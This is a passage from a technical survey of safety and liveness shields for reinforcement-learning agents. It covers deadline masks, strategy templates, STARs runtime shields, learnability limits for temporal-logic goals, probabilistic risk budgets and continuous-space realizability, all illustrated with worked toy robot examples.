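Suppose that *c* + *d*(*s*) ≤ *T* and the agent isn't at the goal. Every admissible action keeps this sum at or below *T*. Each step raises *c* by one, and the fallback's action always reduces *d* by at least one, so that action is admissible and the mask is never empty. Because *c* keeps rising, *d* must reach zero by step *T*, which means the agent has reached the goal.

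This makes a large difference in the building with 20 junctions, where a wrong turn leads back to the entrance and a robot that chooses at random almost never arrives within 100 steps. With a deadline of 100 and a fallback that follows the correct route, the same robot always arrives in time. The mask allows wrong turns until step 80 and only correct turns after that. At step 80, a random policy is on average about one correct turn past the entrance, so the fallback has to make the other 19 or so. The guarantee depends on the fallback having the correct route, and it doesn't show whether the policy has learned that route.

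With a deadline of 20 steps, the mask would block every wrong turn from the start, and no mask could meet a deadline of 19. When only one action is admissible, it has probability 1 whatever its score, so a policy gradient learner learns nothing from that step about how to score the actions. A tight deadline can therefore produce an agent that always arrives but never learns to do so without the mask.

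A short deadline can also force useless actions. Suppose that a parcel arrives during each wait in the Yard with probability 0.1, and that a trip without a parcel is wasted. A sensible policy waits for a parcel and then goes, but the mask sends it off after *k* waits in any case. If the Yard is empty when the robot returns, the results are:

| Maximum waits | Trips without a parcel | Longest gap between visits |
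|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100% | 2 steps |
| 5 | 59% | 7 steps |
| 20 | 12% | 22 steps |
| 50 | 0.5% | 52 steps |

With a limit of 50 steps, the mask rarely interferes with a good policy, but it also allows a bad policy to waste 50 steps before every trip. A longer limit also gives the learner more states to learn, because the count is part of the state.

A deadline can also conflict with safety. If the gate in front of the Dock may stay closed for up to five steps, no shield can guarantee a visit at least every six steps. The gate might close just as the robot returns, and the next visit would then take seven steps: one to return, five to wait and one to go.

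The learned mine pump controller ran into this problem when high water and methane occurred together, because the pump had to run at the very next step. A deadline of several steps would have let the controller wait for a brief methane release to clear, but methane that outlasted the deadline would have caused the same deadlock. RepairRL resolved the conflict by removing the requirement to pump while methane was present, but the shield then no longer limited how long the water could stay high.

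## Strategy templates and shields that force progress

A mask that makes the robot dock has to set a maximum number of waits, and any maximum excludes some good runs. A strategy template avoids this because it requires the robot to dock eventually but sets no maximum. *Synthesizing Permissive Winning Strategy Templates for Parity Games* (Anand, Nayak and Schmuck, 2023) showed how to compute a template such that every strategy that follows it wins.

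### Three kinds of condition

A template consists of local conditions on actions, where the same action in two different states counts as two actions:

- The agent must never take an **unsafe** action.
- The agent may take a **co-live** action only finitely often.
- A **live group** is a set of actions. If the agent infinitely often visits states where these actions start, it must take actions from the group infinitely often.

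The first row of this table is the template for the robot's duty in the Yard. The other rows show how the template changes with the duty. The last two rows assume a second dock to the west, which the robot reaches by *go west*.

| Duty, besides never crashing | Unsafe | Co-live | Live groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Visit the Dock infinitely often | *ram*, *descend* | none | {*go*} |
| Eventually stay in the Yard for good | *ram*, *descend* | *go* | none |
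| Visit both docks infinitely often | *ram*, *descend* | none | {*go*}, {*go west*} |
| Visit either dock infinitely often | *ram*, *descend* | none | {*go*, *go west*} |

In the Yard, the runs that obey the first template are exactly the runs that fulfil the duty, which no mask can achieve. The template is not a mask, and the live group doesn't require the robot to go at the next step, even after a thousand waits.

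A single template can combine two duties by including all the conditions of both, but these conditions may conflict. The first two duties contradict each other, so in their combined template *go* is both co-live and the only action in a live group. A template is conflict-free if every state has an action that is neither unsafe nor co-live, and every state where a live group starts has such an action in that group.

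### Computing a template

The live groups come from information that a liveness-preserving shield discards. In the algorithm for Büchi objectives, each round of the inner loop adds states from which the agent can force the game one stage closer to the goal, and the actions that do this form that round's live group. Actions that leave the winning region are unsafe.

The method also works for parity objectives like those Bernet and colleagues used. Here the agent wins a run if the highest number, or colour, that occurs infinitely often is even, whereas Bernet and colleagues used the smallest. A Büchi objective is the special case in which goal states have colour 2 and all other states have colour 1.

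For a game with *n* states and highest colour *d*, computing a template takes time *n*^(*d* + O(1)), which is polynomial for Büchi objectives but exponential in the number of colours. The algorithm is a small modification of Zielonka's, a standard recursive method for solving parity games, and its worst-case running time is no worse than that of computing a single winning strategy. If the environment behaves randomly and an almost-sure guarantee is enough, a related algorithm takes time (*nd*)^(*d* + O(1)). It requires the set of possible outcomes but not their probabilities.

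### From a template to action probabilities

A template describes good behaviour over an infinite run, but an agent has to choose its next action now. *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) addresses this with Strategy-Template-based Adaptive Runtime Shields (STARs), which shift the policy's action probabilities more strongly the longer an obligation goes unmet. The shield works on a policy that is already trained and needs only its action probabilities.

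It has two settings, an enforcement parameter γ and a threshold θ. At each step, it does the following:

1. **Read the probabilities.** The policy gives the probability of each action in the current state.
2. **Adjust them.** The shield sets every unsafe action to zero. From each co-live action it subtracts γ times the number of times the run has already used that action. To each action in a live group it adds γ times the group's counter, which is the number of times the run has passed through the group's states since it last took one of the group's actions.
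3. **Rescale.** The shield replaces negative values with zero and divides by the total, so that the values are probabilities again.
4. **Cut off small probabilities.** The shield sets every action with probability θ or less to zero and rescales once more.
5. **Act.** The agent draws an action from the result. If it is a live action, its group's counter returns to zero.

Suppose the robot's policy waits with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1, and let γ = 0.1 and θ = 0.05. After *n* waits, *wait* still has the value 0.9, but *go* has risen to 0.1 + 0.1*n*. The total is 1 + 0.1*n*, so after rescaling

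probability of *wait* = 0.9 / (1 + 0.1*n*)

This is 0.9 at first, 0.6 after five waits and 0.45 after ten. At *n* = 170 it reaches 0.05 and the shield blocks further waiting, so the robot has to go.

The shield therefore contains a soft deadline. Any sure guarantee requires a deadline under these conditions, but this one is soft because *go* becomes steadily more likely long before the limit. The robot waits 3.1 times on average, compared with 9 times without the shield, and the chance that it ever reaches 170 waits is about 1 in 10¹⁵⁹.

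The next table varies γ and keeps θ at 0.05. The last column assumes the robot earns 1 point for each wait and nothing for travelling, so docking conflicts with its reward.

| γ | Average waits per trip | Most waits possible | Average reward per step |
|---|---|---|---|
| No shield | 9 | no limit | 0.82 |
| 0.01 | 6.1 | 1,700 | 0.75 |
| 0.1 | 3.1 | 170 | 0.61 |
| 1 | 1.5 | 17 | 0.42 |

These limits depend on the policy, but Anand and colleagues also derive one that holds for every policy. When each state belongs to at most one live group, as in templates for a single Büchi objective, no counter exceeds (1/θ − 1)/γ, provided that number is at least 1. This limit is 190 in the example. A policy that would otherwise wait forever reaches the limit if it is unlucky at every step.

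Without the threshold, *wait* would keep a small positive probability however long the robot had waited, and the guarantee would only be almost-sure.

The threshold must also be smaller than one divided by the number of available actions. With 20 equally likely actions and θ = 0.05, the fourth step would remove all of them.

### What the correctness theorem covers

The main theorem is that the shielded policy follows the template, and so achieves the objective from anywhere in the winning region. Each kind of condition has a short proof:

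- An unsafe action always has probability zero.
- After 1/γ uses, the shield has subtracted at least 1 from a co-live action, so its value can't be positive. With γ = 0.1 the agent can use it at most ten times. If the policy chooses it with probability 0.1, the agent can use it only once.
- Suppose a run keeps visiting a live group's states but eventually stops taking its actions. The counter then grows without limit, the share of all other actions falls below θ, and the shield removes them. The agent has to take a live action, which contradicts the assumption.

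The theorem requires a finite transition graph, a conflict-free winning template, and fixed positive values of γ and θ. The policy must also give every action a positive probability, because if it were certain to take an unsafe action, the shield would have no safe-action probabilities to rescale. A designer can meet this condition by adding a tiny probability to every action before applying the shield.

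The result is sure or almost-sure depending on the template. If the robot's wheels slip so that *go* fails half the time, the Yard has an almost-sure template but no sure one. A failed attempt still counts as taking the live action and resets the counter, so the soft deadline limits the time until the robot next tries to leave, not the time until it arrives.

Anand and colleagues intend operators to change γ while the agent runs. For example, a robot could follow its reward closely most of the time and switch to a high γ when its battery runs low. The proof still works if γ varies, as long as it stays above some positive minimum. If γ can shrink towards zero as the robot waits, the increase can become too weak to force progress.

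### How little the shield can interfere

Under the standard of minimal interference, a safety shield may block an action only if it creates a risk that no later choice can remove. This standard doesn't carry over to liveness, because another wait in the Yard never does irreparable damage, so a shield that met the standard could never block it.

Anand and colleagues instead measure how far the shielded policy departs from the original. They prove in three results that the designer can make this difference arbitrarily small by choosing small enough γ and θ.

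The first result covers finite histories that can still be continued to satisfy the objective. For any length and tolerance ε, the shield's settings can be chosen so that every such history of that length is at most ε less likely with the shield than without it. In the Yard, the original policy begins with ten waits in a row with probability 0.349. The shield lowers this to 0.010 with γ = 0.1, but only to 0.333 with γ = 0.001. With the smaller γ, however, the limit is 17,000 waits.

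The second result concerns the expected long-run average of the distance between the original and shielded action probabilities, where each step's distance is multiplied by a weight that may depend on the history. This average can be brought below any ε, but only if the template consists entirely of live groups. Unsafe and co-live actions must eventually stop, however much the policy favours them, so no setting can make the effect of removing them arbitrarily small.

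In the proof, the bound on the cost of liveness includes a term proportional to γ/(1 − *m*)², where *m* is the highest probability with which the policy passes up an available live action, leaving aside states where it always takes one. This multiplies γ by 100 for the robot that goes 10% of the time, and by 10,000 for one that goes 1% of the time. A policy that rarely makes progress by itself therefore needs a much smaller γ to stay within the same bound.

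The third result is that if the winning region includes every state, the discounted reward, in which later rewards count for less, can stay within ε of the original. This follows from the result on finite histories, because rewards in the distant future hardly matter. The Yard doesn't meet this condition, since the Cellar and Crash are outside the winning region. Anand and colleagues suggest training the policy under a safety shield that keeps it inside the region, then adding STARs.

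For average reward, the agent must also be able to reach any state from any other, and the highest colour must be even. The policy can then collect reward for a long time, make a short detour to the goal and return. If the robot could not return to the only high-reward spot after leaving it, a single visit to the Dock would make it lose all later reward, and no value of γ would prevent this.

None of these results identifies a least intrusive shield, because a smaller γ always allows longer waits, just as a mask that allows *k* + 1 waits is looser than one that allows *k*.

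### When the policy undoes the progress

Each live group covers only one stage of the route, which is a problem if the policy tends to return to the start before finishing.

In the building with 20 junctions, every wrong turn leads back to the entrance, so a robot that turns at random needs 2,097,150 steps on average. Each junction has its own live group, which contains the correct turn. The shield raises the probability of the correct turn after each mistake at a junction, but it resets that junction's counter as soon as the robot turns correctly there, even if the robot then takes a wrong turn at the next junction.

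With γ = 0.1, the robot averages 1.88 attempts at a junction for each correct turn, compared with 2 without the shield. These factors multiply over 20 junctions, so the robot still needs about 635,000 steps. With γ = 1, it needs about 56,000. The fallback controller with a deadline of 100 steps always got the same robot to its destination in time, because it kept control until the robot arrived.

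A related theorem covers how often the agent visits its goal. For templates with a sure guarantee, suitable settings make every run spend at least a chosen share of its steps in states with even colours, where that share can be up to one divided by the number of states. But for fixed settings, the lower bound in the proof shrinks by a factor of (1/θ − 1)/γ with each further stage between the agent and the goal. In the worst case, STARs are therefore a poor way to enforce a long sequence of steps that the policy hasn't learned.

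### Experiments on grids, in a kitchen and on the Moon

Anand and colleagues first tested the shield on FactoryBot, a set of 383 random grid worlds ranging from 5 × 5 to 13 × 13 cells. For each grid, they computed a policy that maximised average reward and ignored a separate goal region. The shield then had to make the robot visit that region infinitely often. The reward lay close to the goal region in 194 grids and far from it in the other 189. Each test lasted 100,000 steps.

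The robot can get from any cell to any other in such a world, so a policy that gives every action a fixed positive probability reaches the goal with probability one even without a shield, and the useful measure is how often it gets there. Anand and colleagues compared shielding the policy with making it more random. At a similar average reward, the shielded robot visited the goal far more often. Adding randomness never raised the frequency beyond a very low level, because the robot wandered all over the grid and reached the goal by accident.

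A higher γ brought more visits to the goal and less reward. Both effects were stronger when the goal was far from the reward, since each visit then took the robot away from the reward for longer. The theory predicts this trade-off, but it was tested only on grids of at most 169 cells. Anand and colleagues also couldn't compare STARs with the closest earlier liveness shield, a 2019 method by Guy Avni and colleagues, because its software wasn't publicly available.

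The conference version, also titled *Follow the STARs* (Anand, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), adds a scalability test in Overcooked-AI, a simulated kitchen where two agents cook soups together. The shield has to ensure that they keep producing soups that meet additional recipe requirements. The kitchens had between 68,000 and 2.2 million states. Computing the shield, which has to be done only once, before deployment, took about an hour for the largest. The results reported for the kitchens are computing times, so they show that the method can handle large graphs but not how well the agents performed.

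The conference version also gives figures for LunarLander, in which a spacecraft has to land using its thrusters. The true state has eight continuous dimensions, so there is no finite graph to work from. Anand and colleagues divided the lander's position into a 60 × 60 grid and pretended that each action moved it by exactly one cell. They trained a policy for 50,000 steps to land safely anywhere, and then used shields to steer it to a randomly placed pad. Over 200 random starts, the results were:

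| Shield | Landed on the pad | Average steps to land there |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10.5% | 5,868 |
| Safety only | 31% | 8,082 |
| STARs | 87% | 4,650 |

The safety shield was meant to keep the lander from leaving the area or coming down outside the pad. It tripled the success rate but made successful landings slower. STARs also pushed the lander towards the pad, which accounts for most of the improvement. The lander still missed in 13% of cases, and the 87% success rate depends on choosing γ well. The correctness theorem doesn't apply here because the grid doesn't accurately model how the lander moves, so the results are evidence that STARs are a useful heuristic but don't establish a guarantee.

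### New goals and broken actions

Because the conditions in a template are local, an operator can add a goal without retraining the policy. If the western dock opens while the robot is working, the shield gains a second live group, {*go west*}. Its counter rises each time the robot takes any other action in the Yard, including heading to the original Dock, so the robot can't put off the western dock forever by working elsewhere.

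If an action fails permanently, the shield marks it as unsafe and resolves any resulting conflict. If the action is only temporarily unavailable, the shield leaves it out of the template until it works again.

These updates preserve the guarantee only if the agent is inside the winning region for the combined goals at the time of the update. A submarine that is already too deep when its oxygen consumption doubles is outside that region, and a new template can't restore the guarantee. Anand and colleagues point out that many robots can retrace their path from any safe position. For these robots, adding another place to visit never shrinks the winning region, and this was true of the FactoryBot tests with changing goals.

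### When both sides move at once

STARs rely on templates for turn-based games. But two robots in a warehouse usually move at the same time, without seeing each other's choice first. *Concurrent Permissive Strategy Templates* (Anand, Baier and colleagues, 2026) extends templates to such concurrent games.

In their example, a robot has to enter a green area alone. It and a second robot can each move clockwise or anticlockwise. If the first robot always makes the same choice in a given position, the second can choose the move that blocks it. If the first robot chooses each direction with positive probability, it eventually gets in alone with probability one, whatever the second robot does.

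A live group must therefore become a condition on probabilities. For each action the opponent might take, the template lists the agent's actions that would make progress against it. Each visit to the group's states contributes the total probability of the list that the agent is least likely to choose from, and these contributions must sum to infinity over all visits. For co-live actions, the sum of their probabilities must stay finite.

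The same sums determine whether a robot with a shrinking probability of *go* is certain to leave the Yard. A probability of 1/(*n* + 1) at step *n* satisfies a live condition on *go*, while 1/(*n* + 1)² satisfies only a co-live condition.

Anand, Baier and colleagues provide templates for safety, Büchi and co-Büchi objectives, but not for parity objectives in general. A co-Büchi objective requires eventually staying in a given set of states for good. The safety template includes every winning strategy, but the other two leave some out. All three are conflict-free, so there is always a simple strategy that follows them. It ignores the unsafe and co-live actions and gives every other action a fixed positive probability.

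To test whether goals can be added later, the team converted 171 turn-based games from a synthesis competition into concurrent ones and selected four with at least 20 states. They then combined each game's template with templates for randomly chosen new objectives. Adding one Büchi objective to another caused a conflict in at most 36% of cases. Conflicts were more common with several new objectives or with co-Büchi ones. A conflict doesn't prove the goals are incompatible, because the method can fail to find a strategy that exists. The converted games also don't preserve the original interaction between the players, so these rates may not apply to real systems.

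They also simulated the two robots 10,000 times for each of several settings. The first robot needed about three steps to get into the green area alone when it chose both directions equally often. When it watched the second robot and gradually favoured the direction that worked better, it was noticeably faster against an opponent with a fixed preference. An opponent that noticed this could use it to delay the first robot, but the probability of keeping it out forever was zero as long as the first robot still followed the template.

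## What the guarantee needs to know about the environment

Most of the guarantees so far assume an accurate model of the environment. A model can give the wrong probability for an outcome or be wrong about whether the outcome is possible. Errors about what is possible do more damage, and they affect guarantees of progress more than guarantees of safety.

### Transitions that don't exist

A transition is possible if its probability is above zero. Carr and colleagues prove two theorems about shields computed from a model whose transitions may differ from the real ones:

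- **Avoiding harm:** the shield remains valid if the model includes every transition that is possible in reality. The model may also include transitions that never happen.
- **Reaching a goal while avoiding harm:** the shield remains valid if the model includes exactly the transitions that are possible in reality.

As before, the shield doesn't depend on how likely each transition is, although the robot's waiting time does.

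A safety shield allows an action only if every next state the model predicts for it is safe. If some of those states never occur in reality, the rest are still safe. A shield for reaching a goal also depends on a route to that goal, and an extra transition in the model can create a route that doesn't exist in reality.

Suppose the Dock has a door that sticks. In the designer's model, *go* takes the robot to the Dock half the time and otherwise leaves it in the Yard. But someone has locked the door, so *go* always leaves the robot in the Yard. The shield still blocks *ram* and *descend*, and the robot never crashes. The shield also allows *wait* and *go*, because the model contains a route from the Yard to the Dock. A fair policy then tries *go* infinitely often but never reaches the Dock.

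Treating the environment as an opponent avoids this error. If the opponent decides whether the door opens, the extra transition only gives it another option, and a strategy that wins against an opponent with that option still wins when the option is removed. But as with the gate in front of the Dock, a shield then exists only if the designer assumes that the door opens infinitely often, which is false because the door is locked.

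Carr and colleagues prove that an exact set of transitions is sufficient to guarantee reaching a goal, but not that it is always necessary. For example, if the model leaves out a staircase from the Cellar to the Yard, the shield blocks *descend* unnecessarily, but the robot can still reach the Dock.

When the agent can observe its state, the proof for fair policies suggests a way to work with an uncertain model. The designer keeps one list of transitions that might exist and another of transitions that certainly exist. An action is admissible only if every state it might lead to is inside the region, and every state in the region needs a path to the goal made of transitions that certainly exist. If the designer isn't sure that the door can open, there is no such path from the Yard to the Dock, so the designer learns before deployment that there is no guarantee.

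### What samples can show

An agent could try to fill in these lists from experience. If the robot gets through the door once, the transition certainly exists, but a thousand failures would not rule it out, because the door might still open once in a million attempts.

*Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues, 2026) notes that, for this reason, confidence intervals can't prove a transition absent. A common workaround is to assume a minimum probability for every possible transition. If that minimum is 1%, the designer can conclude with 95% confidence after 299 failed attempts that the door never opens, because 0.99²⁹⁹ is just under 0.05.

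Without an assumption like this, no learning algorithm can give the usual kind of guarantee for an open-ended goal. In *On the (In)Tractability of Reinforcement Learning for LTL Objectives*, Yang, Littman and Carbin (2021) use the probably approximately correct (PAC) standard. With probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm must produce a policy whose chance of satisfying a temporal-logic formula is within ε of the best possible. The number of samples may depend on ε, δ and the numbers of states and actions, but not on the transition probabilities, which the learner doesn't know. Yang and colleagues prove that an algorithm can meet this standard for every environment only if a fixed number of steps is always enough to determine whether a run satisfies the formula.

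A version of their counterexample can be set in the Yard. Suppose the robot must press a red or a green button at every step. One button sends it permanently to the Dock and the other sends it permanently to the Cellar, but each press works only with positive probability *p* and otherwise does nothing. The robot reaches the Dock with probability one if it always presses the correct button, and never if it always presses the wrong one.

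Until a press works, the robot has no evidence about which button is which. Swapping the buttons would reverse the correct answer without changing anything the robot has seen. After *N* presses, the chance that it has seen any effect is at most 1 − (1 − *p*)ᴺ. To meet the PAC standard for both arrangements of the buttons, the learner needs

*N* ≥ log(2δ) / log(1 − *p*)

With δ = 0.05, this is 2,302 presses if *p* is one in a thousand and about 2.3 million if *p* is one in a million. No fixed number of presses is enough for every *p*, even if the learner can restart from the Yard at any time.

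A deadline removes the difficulty. If the robot has only ten presses and *p* is one in a million, even the correct button gets it to the Dock with a probability of about 0.00001, so guessing wrong barely lowers its chance of getting there. If *p* is large enough for the choice to matter, the robot can identify the correct button from a manageable number of samples.

This limit affects safety properties too. "Never enter the Cellar" is just as hard to learn, since the robot doesn't know which button to avoid. "Visit the Dock at least once every ten steps" is also a safety property, but the requirement never ends, so checking a fixed number of steps can't confirm that a run satisfies it.

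If the designer knows which button leads to the Dock, the robot needs no samples, however small *p* is. A shield for a goal requires this kind of knowledge. However, knowing which transitions are possible is not always enough when the goal can't be reached with probability one. Suppose either button can lead to either place, but one leads to the Dock two times in three and the other leads to the Cellar two times in three. Swapping the buttons doesn't change which transitions are possible, so the learner again needs an unknown number of presses to find the better one.

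Yang and colleagues tested existing algorithms on the two-button problem, with *p* between 0.1 and 0.001. The number of samples needed for a 90% chance of a near-optimal policy rose steeply as *p* fell. They point out that PAC guarantees become possible if the minimum transition probability is known. Another option is an algorithm that stops after a set time and reports a bound on how far its policy is from optimal. In the worst case, the bound is only that the error is at most 1, which is uninformative.

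### Rewarding a goal that never ends

A designer can also train a policy towards a liveness property without a mask, by turning the property into a reward. This is possible for omega-regular objectives, the properties of infinite runs that a finite automaton can check, such as the Dock duty.

Hahn and colleagues published one such construction in 2019. Applied to the Yard, it works like a biased coin that the environment tosses at every visit to the Dock. With probability 1 − ζ, the run ends and the robot receives a reward of 1. Otherwise the run continues, and there are no other rewards. A robot that would visit the Dock *K* times in total receives the reward with probability 1 − ζᴷ, so its expected reward is

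1 − E[ζᴷ]

where E is the average over all runs. In the Yard, the best possible value is 1, and a policy achieves it only if it visits the Dock infinitely often with probability one.

The choice of ζ matters when even the best policy might fail. Suppose two roads lead to the Dock:

- The icy road always gets the robot there, but each return trip carries a 1% risk of sliding into the Cellar. A robot that keeps using it makes 100 visits on average and then never docks again.
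- The gravel road is perfectly safe once the robot is on it, but the robot has only an 80% chance of getting onto it and otherwise falls into the Cellar.

Only the gravel road gives the robot any chance of docking forever. Its expected reward is 0.8 for every ζ, while the icy road's is (1 − ζ)/(1 − 0.99ζ). With ζ = 0.9, the icy road's expected reward is 0.917, so the optimal policy takes the icy road even though it is certain to fail. The gravel road becomes better once ζ exceeds about 0.962. If the risk of sliding is 0.01% instead of 1%, ζ has to exceed 0.9996 for the gravel road to be better.

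Every finite environment has a value of ζ above which an optimal policy also maximizes the chance of satisfying the objective, but that value depends on transition probabilities the learner doesn't know. Yang and colleagues therefore classify this construction as one that matches temporal logic only in a limit.

The guarantee also covers only optimal policies, and finite training may not find one. With ζ = 0.9, a robot that docks 66 times and then waits forever has a nearly optimal expected reward of 0.999, but it is certain to violate the duty. The reward also does not prevent crashes during training.

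*Computably Continuous Reinforcement-Learning Objectives are PAC-learnable* (Yang, Littman and Carbin, 2023) gives a sufficient condition for learning from finitely many samples. For every ε there must be a number of steps *H* such that any two runs that agree for the first *H* steps have scores within ε of each other. Discounted reward meets this condition because rewards far in the future barely affect the score. The Dock duty does not meet it because a robot that has waited for *H* steps could still dock forever or never dock at all.

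The coin-toss reward fails the condition for the same reason, unless the designer also discounts for time. Yang and colleagues prove that a related discounted construction by Bozkurt and colleagues is PAC-learnable. But the learner approximates the discounted score, and a policy can come close to the best score without docking forever.

### Accepting some risk

When the robot's wheels slip, a deadline can hold only with high probability, so the designer has to decide how much risk of failure to accept.

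Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues (2020), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields*, compute the risk of each action, assuming that the agent makes the safest possible choices afterwards. Their shield admits an action if

δ × (risk of the action) ≤ (lowest risk of any action in that state)

With δ = 1, the shield allows only the safest actions, and with δ = 0 it allows every action. It always allows the safest action, so it never causes a deadlock.

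This rule limits how much each action can raise the risk, but not the risk of the whole run. With ten steps to reach the Dock and a *go* that works half the time, the robot's lowest risk of missing the deadline is 1/1024. Waiting once uses up one attempt and doubles the risk to 1/512. With δ = 0.5, the shield allows an action to double the risk, so it allows *wait*. At the next step the lowest achievable risk is 1/512, so the shield allows *wait* again, although it doubles the risk to 1/256. This continues to the last step, where *go* fails with probability ½ and *wait* fails for certain. The shield therefore allows the robot to wait at every step, which makes it certain to miss the deadline.

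Jansen and colleagues acknowledge that a series of bad choices can make a violation highly likely. They considered a stricter rule that assumes the worst choices after each action, but it could block every action or leave the agent too little freedom.

They tested their shield on the arcade game *Pac-Man*, looking ten steps ahead. During 300 training games in a small maze with one ghost, it raised the share of games won from 4% to 84%. In a large maze with four ghosts, the average score rose from −129 to 340, but the agent never won with or without the shield. Ten steps of lookahead weren't enough to keep the ghosts from surrounding it. In *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning*, Könighofer, Rudolf and colleagues (2022) calculate the risks while the agent is running, so they don't have to analyse every state in advance. They also warn that, with a limited horizon, the agent may reach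 a state in which every action is dangerous.

Jansen and colleagues also suggest lowering δ when the agent stops making progress and restoring it when progress resumes. Lowering δ increases the risk, and although it may free an agent that the shield has trapped in a livelock, they don't prove that it will. Their theorems show that the shield never removes the safest actions and never introduces a deadlock, but they don't cover whether the agent reaches a goal.

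### Limiting the risk of the whole run

*Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs* (Heck, Macák and colleagues, 2026) analyses why local limits fail. In one example, an agent faces two optional risks of 10% each, then a 10% risk it can't avoid. Taking one optional risk brings the total to 19%, and taking both brings it to 27.1%. If the limit is 20%, a correct shield should allow the second optional risk only if the agent declined the first, so it needs a record of earlier choices.

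Memory alone doesn't solve the problem. Suppose a coin toss sends a robot to the east gate or the west gate, and each gate has a shortcut that always destroys the robot. If the probability of destruction may be at most 50%, a policy may take the shortcut at one gate but not at both. When the robot chooses the eastern shortcut, the shield has no information about what the policy would have done at the west gate. If the shield admits both shortcuts, it admits a policy that always destroys the robot. If it blocks either one, it interferes with a policy that takes only that shortcut and is therefore within the limit. Heck and colleagues prove that for any limit strictly between 0 and 1, there is an environment in which no shield can both enforce the limit and leave every acceptable policy unchanged.

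They therefore aim for a shield that couldn't allow any further policy without exceeding the limit. There are usually many such shields. In the example, one allows only the eastern shortcut and another only the western. The construction approaches one of them step by step:

1. Start with a shield that admits only the safest actions.
2. Take a choice that the agent has proposed, together with the history before it, and provisionally allow it.
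3. Compute the highest risk of any policy that the enlarged shield allows.
4. Keep the addition if this risk is within the limit. Otherwise discard it.

The choices can come from old logs or from the agent's current training. During training, the shield may change only between episodes. If it changed during an episode, the combination of versions could exceed the limit even if each version were safe on its own.

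In one experiment, a simulated delivery drone pursued its reward without regard to safety, and the limit on the probability of a crash was 20%. The results were:

| Shield | Probability of a crash | Share of choices allowed |
|---|---|---|
| None | 24.0% | 100% |
| Only the safest actions | 0% | 20.7% |
| Local limit on each action | 24.0% | 100% |
| Built during operation | 16.0% | 53.8% |
| Built from logs | 20.0% | 65.6% |

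The local limit had no effect, while the shield built from logs used the whole allowance without exceeding it. But for a drone that acted at random, the new shields allowed no more choices than the most cautious one. The local limit allowed more choices and kept the risk at about 5%.

These theorems assume that the designer knows every transition probability, and they cover only avoiding harm. But a missed deadline can count as harm. In the example with slipping wheels, suppose the probability of missing the ten-step deadline must be at most 1%. The probability that seven attempts all fail is 1/128, which is within the limit, but for six attempts it is 1/64, which exceeds it. Any shield that enforces the limit must therefore stop a robot that doesn't randomise from waiting a fourth time, which forces progress as a deadline does in an environment without chance.

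### When the probabilities are uncertain

Hamel-De le Court and colleagues drop the assumption that the transition probabilities are known. They sample every action in every state and compute a range for each probability. Their shield must then keep the risk within the limit for the worst probabilities in those ranges.

It does so with a violation budget, which starts at the permitted risk. At each step, the policy chooses an action and assigns a new budget to each possible next state. The average of these new budgets, weighted by the worst-case probabilities, must not exceed the current budget. Each state's budget must be at least the unavoidable risk from that state.

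When the probabilities are known, this also handles the two gates. Before the coin toss, the policy has a budget of 0.5. It can assign 1 to the east gate and 0 to the west, or the reverse, but it can't assign 1 to both. The policy therefore fixes a value in advance even for the gate it won't visit, and the shields of Heck and colleagues lack this information. This lets Hamel-De le Court and colleagues prove that every policy that obeys the shield is safe and that, under mild conditions, the best such policy earns almost as much reward as the best safe policy.

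For an unknown environment, the safety guarantee holds with the same confidence as the probability ranges. In tests on three simulated tasks with 95% confidence, the robust shields met the required safety level whenever there were enough samples to construct them. Shields that treated the estimated probabilities as exact often earned more reward, but frequently fell short of the required level when samples were scarce. The robust shields became less restrictive with more samples, up to 20,000 for each action in each state.

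Like those of Heck and colleagues, these theorems cover safety properties, so they apply to a goal only if it has a deadline. If a door is locked, the designer has no evidence that it can open. After 100 failed attempts, the 95% range for the probability that the door opens is 0 to 3.6%. Since the worst case is 0, no shield can guarantee any chance of reaching the Dock. One success in 100 attempts raises the lower end to about 0.025%. With that evidence, the designer would have to allow about 9,100 attempts to guarantee a 90% chance of getting through.

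## Continuous actions and filters that stall

The robot in the Yard had four actions, but a real robot sets speeds and steering angles that can take any value in a range. A program can't list all the states and actions of such a robot, so the constructions for finite games don't apply directly. Even the most basic guarantee, that some action is always admissible, needs a different kind of proof.

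### Checking that an action is always admissible

Suppose a robot is driving along a track towards a wall, at distance *d* from the wall and with speed *v*. At each step it changes its speed by some amount *a* between −1 and 1, and then moves *v* + *a* closer to the wall. It can't reverse.

A mask that only forbids hitting the wall at the next step can run out of actions. With *d* = 1 and *v* = 3, even full braking leaves a speed of 2, and the robot crashes. A stricter mask requires the new distance to be at least half the square of the new speed. If the current state satisfies this condition, so that *d* ≥ *v*²/2, then some action preserves it:

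- If *v* is at least 1, the robot can brake fully. The new distance is at least *v*²/2 − (*v* − 1), which equals ((*v* − 1)² + 1)/2. The mask requires only (*v* − 1)²/2.
- If *v* is less than 1, the robot can stop where it is.

This is the same argument that rules out deadlock in a finite safety game, except that an inequality, rather than a list of states, describes the region. The claim is that for every state in the region, some action leads back into the region. When the conditions are polynomial inequalities over the real numbers, an algorithm can decide whether such a claim is true, although it may take a very long time.

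In *Realizable Continuous-Space Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Kim, Corsi and colleagues (2025) call a shield realizable if it can produce a safe action in every state. They check this before deployment, and if the check fails, the designer has to revise the requirements. They also prove that the check is decidable for shields with memory. Hamel-De le Court and colleagues similarly call a shield with a violation budget realizable if, after any history that complies with the shield, there is a way to continue complying.

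Testing is a poor substitute for such a proof. Kim and colleagues found configurations in which the shield never failed in 500 episodes but was still unrealizable. With 95% confidence, 500 episodes without a failure show only that the failure rate is below about 0.6%.

A realizable shield can still leave the agent stuck. In a navigation task, Kim and colleagues found that a shield against collisions stopped the crashes, but the robot often moved back and forth until it ran out of time. Adding a rule against loops, which requires the shield to remember past behaviour, restored the success rate. Their method also kept several agents moving as particles in a plane safe without reducing their success rate.

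In a continuous space, a rule against loops must do more than forbid exact repeats, because a robot can swing back and forth forever without returning to exactly the same point. Suppose a mask keeps each new position at least 1 metre from all earlier ones in a room of 10 × 10 metres. Discs of radius half a metre around these positions can't overlap, so the room has space for at most 154 of them. Within that many steps, the robot must either reach its goal or run out of admissible actions. If a realizability check excludes the second outcome, the rule sets a deadline for reaching the goal. A rule that remembers only the last few positions is easier to satisfy, but it still allows longer loops.

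### A filter that stops at an obstacle

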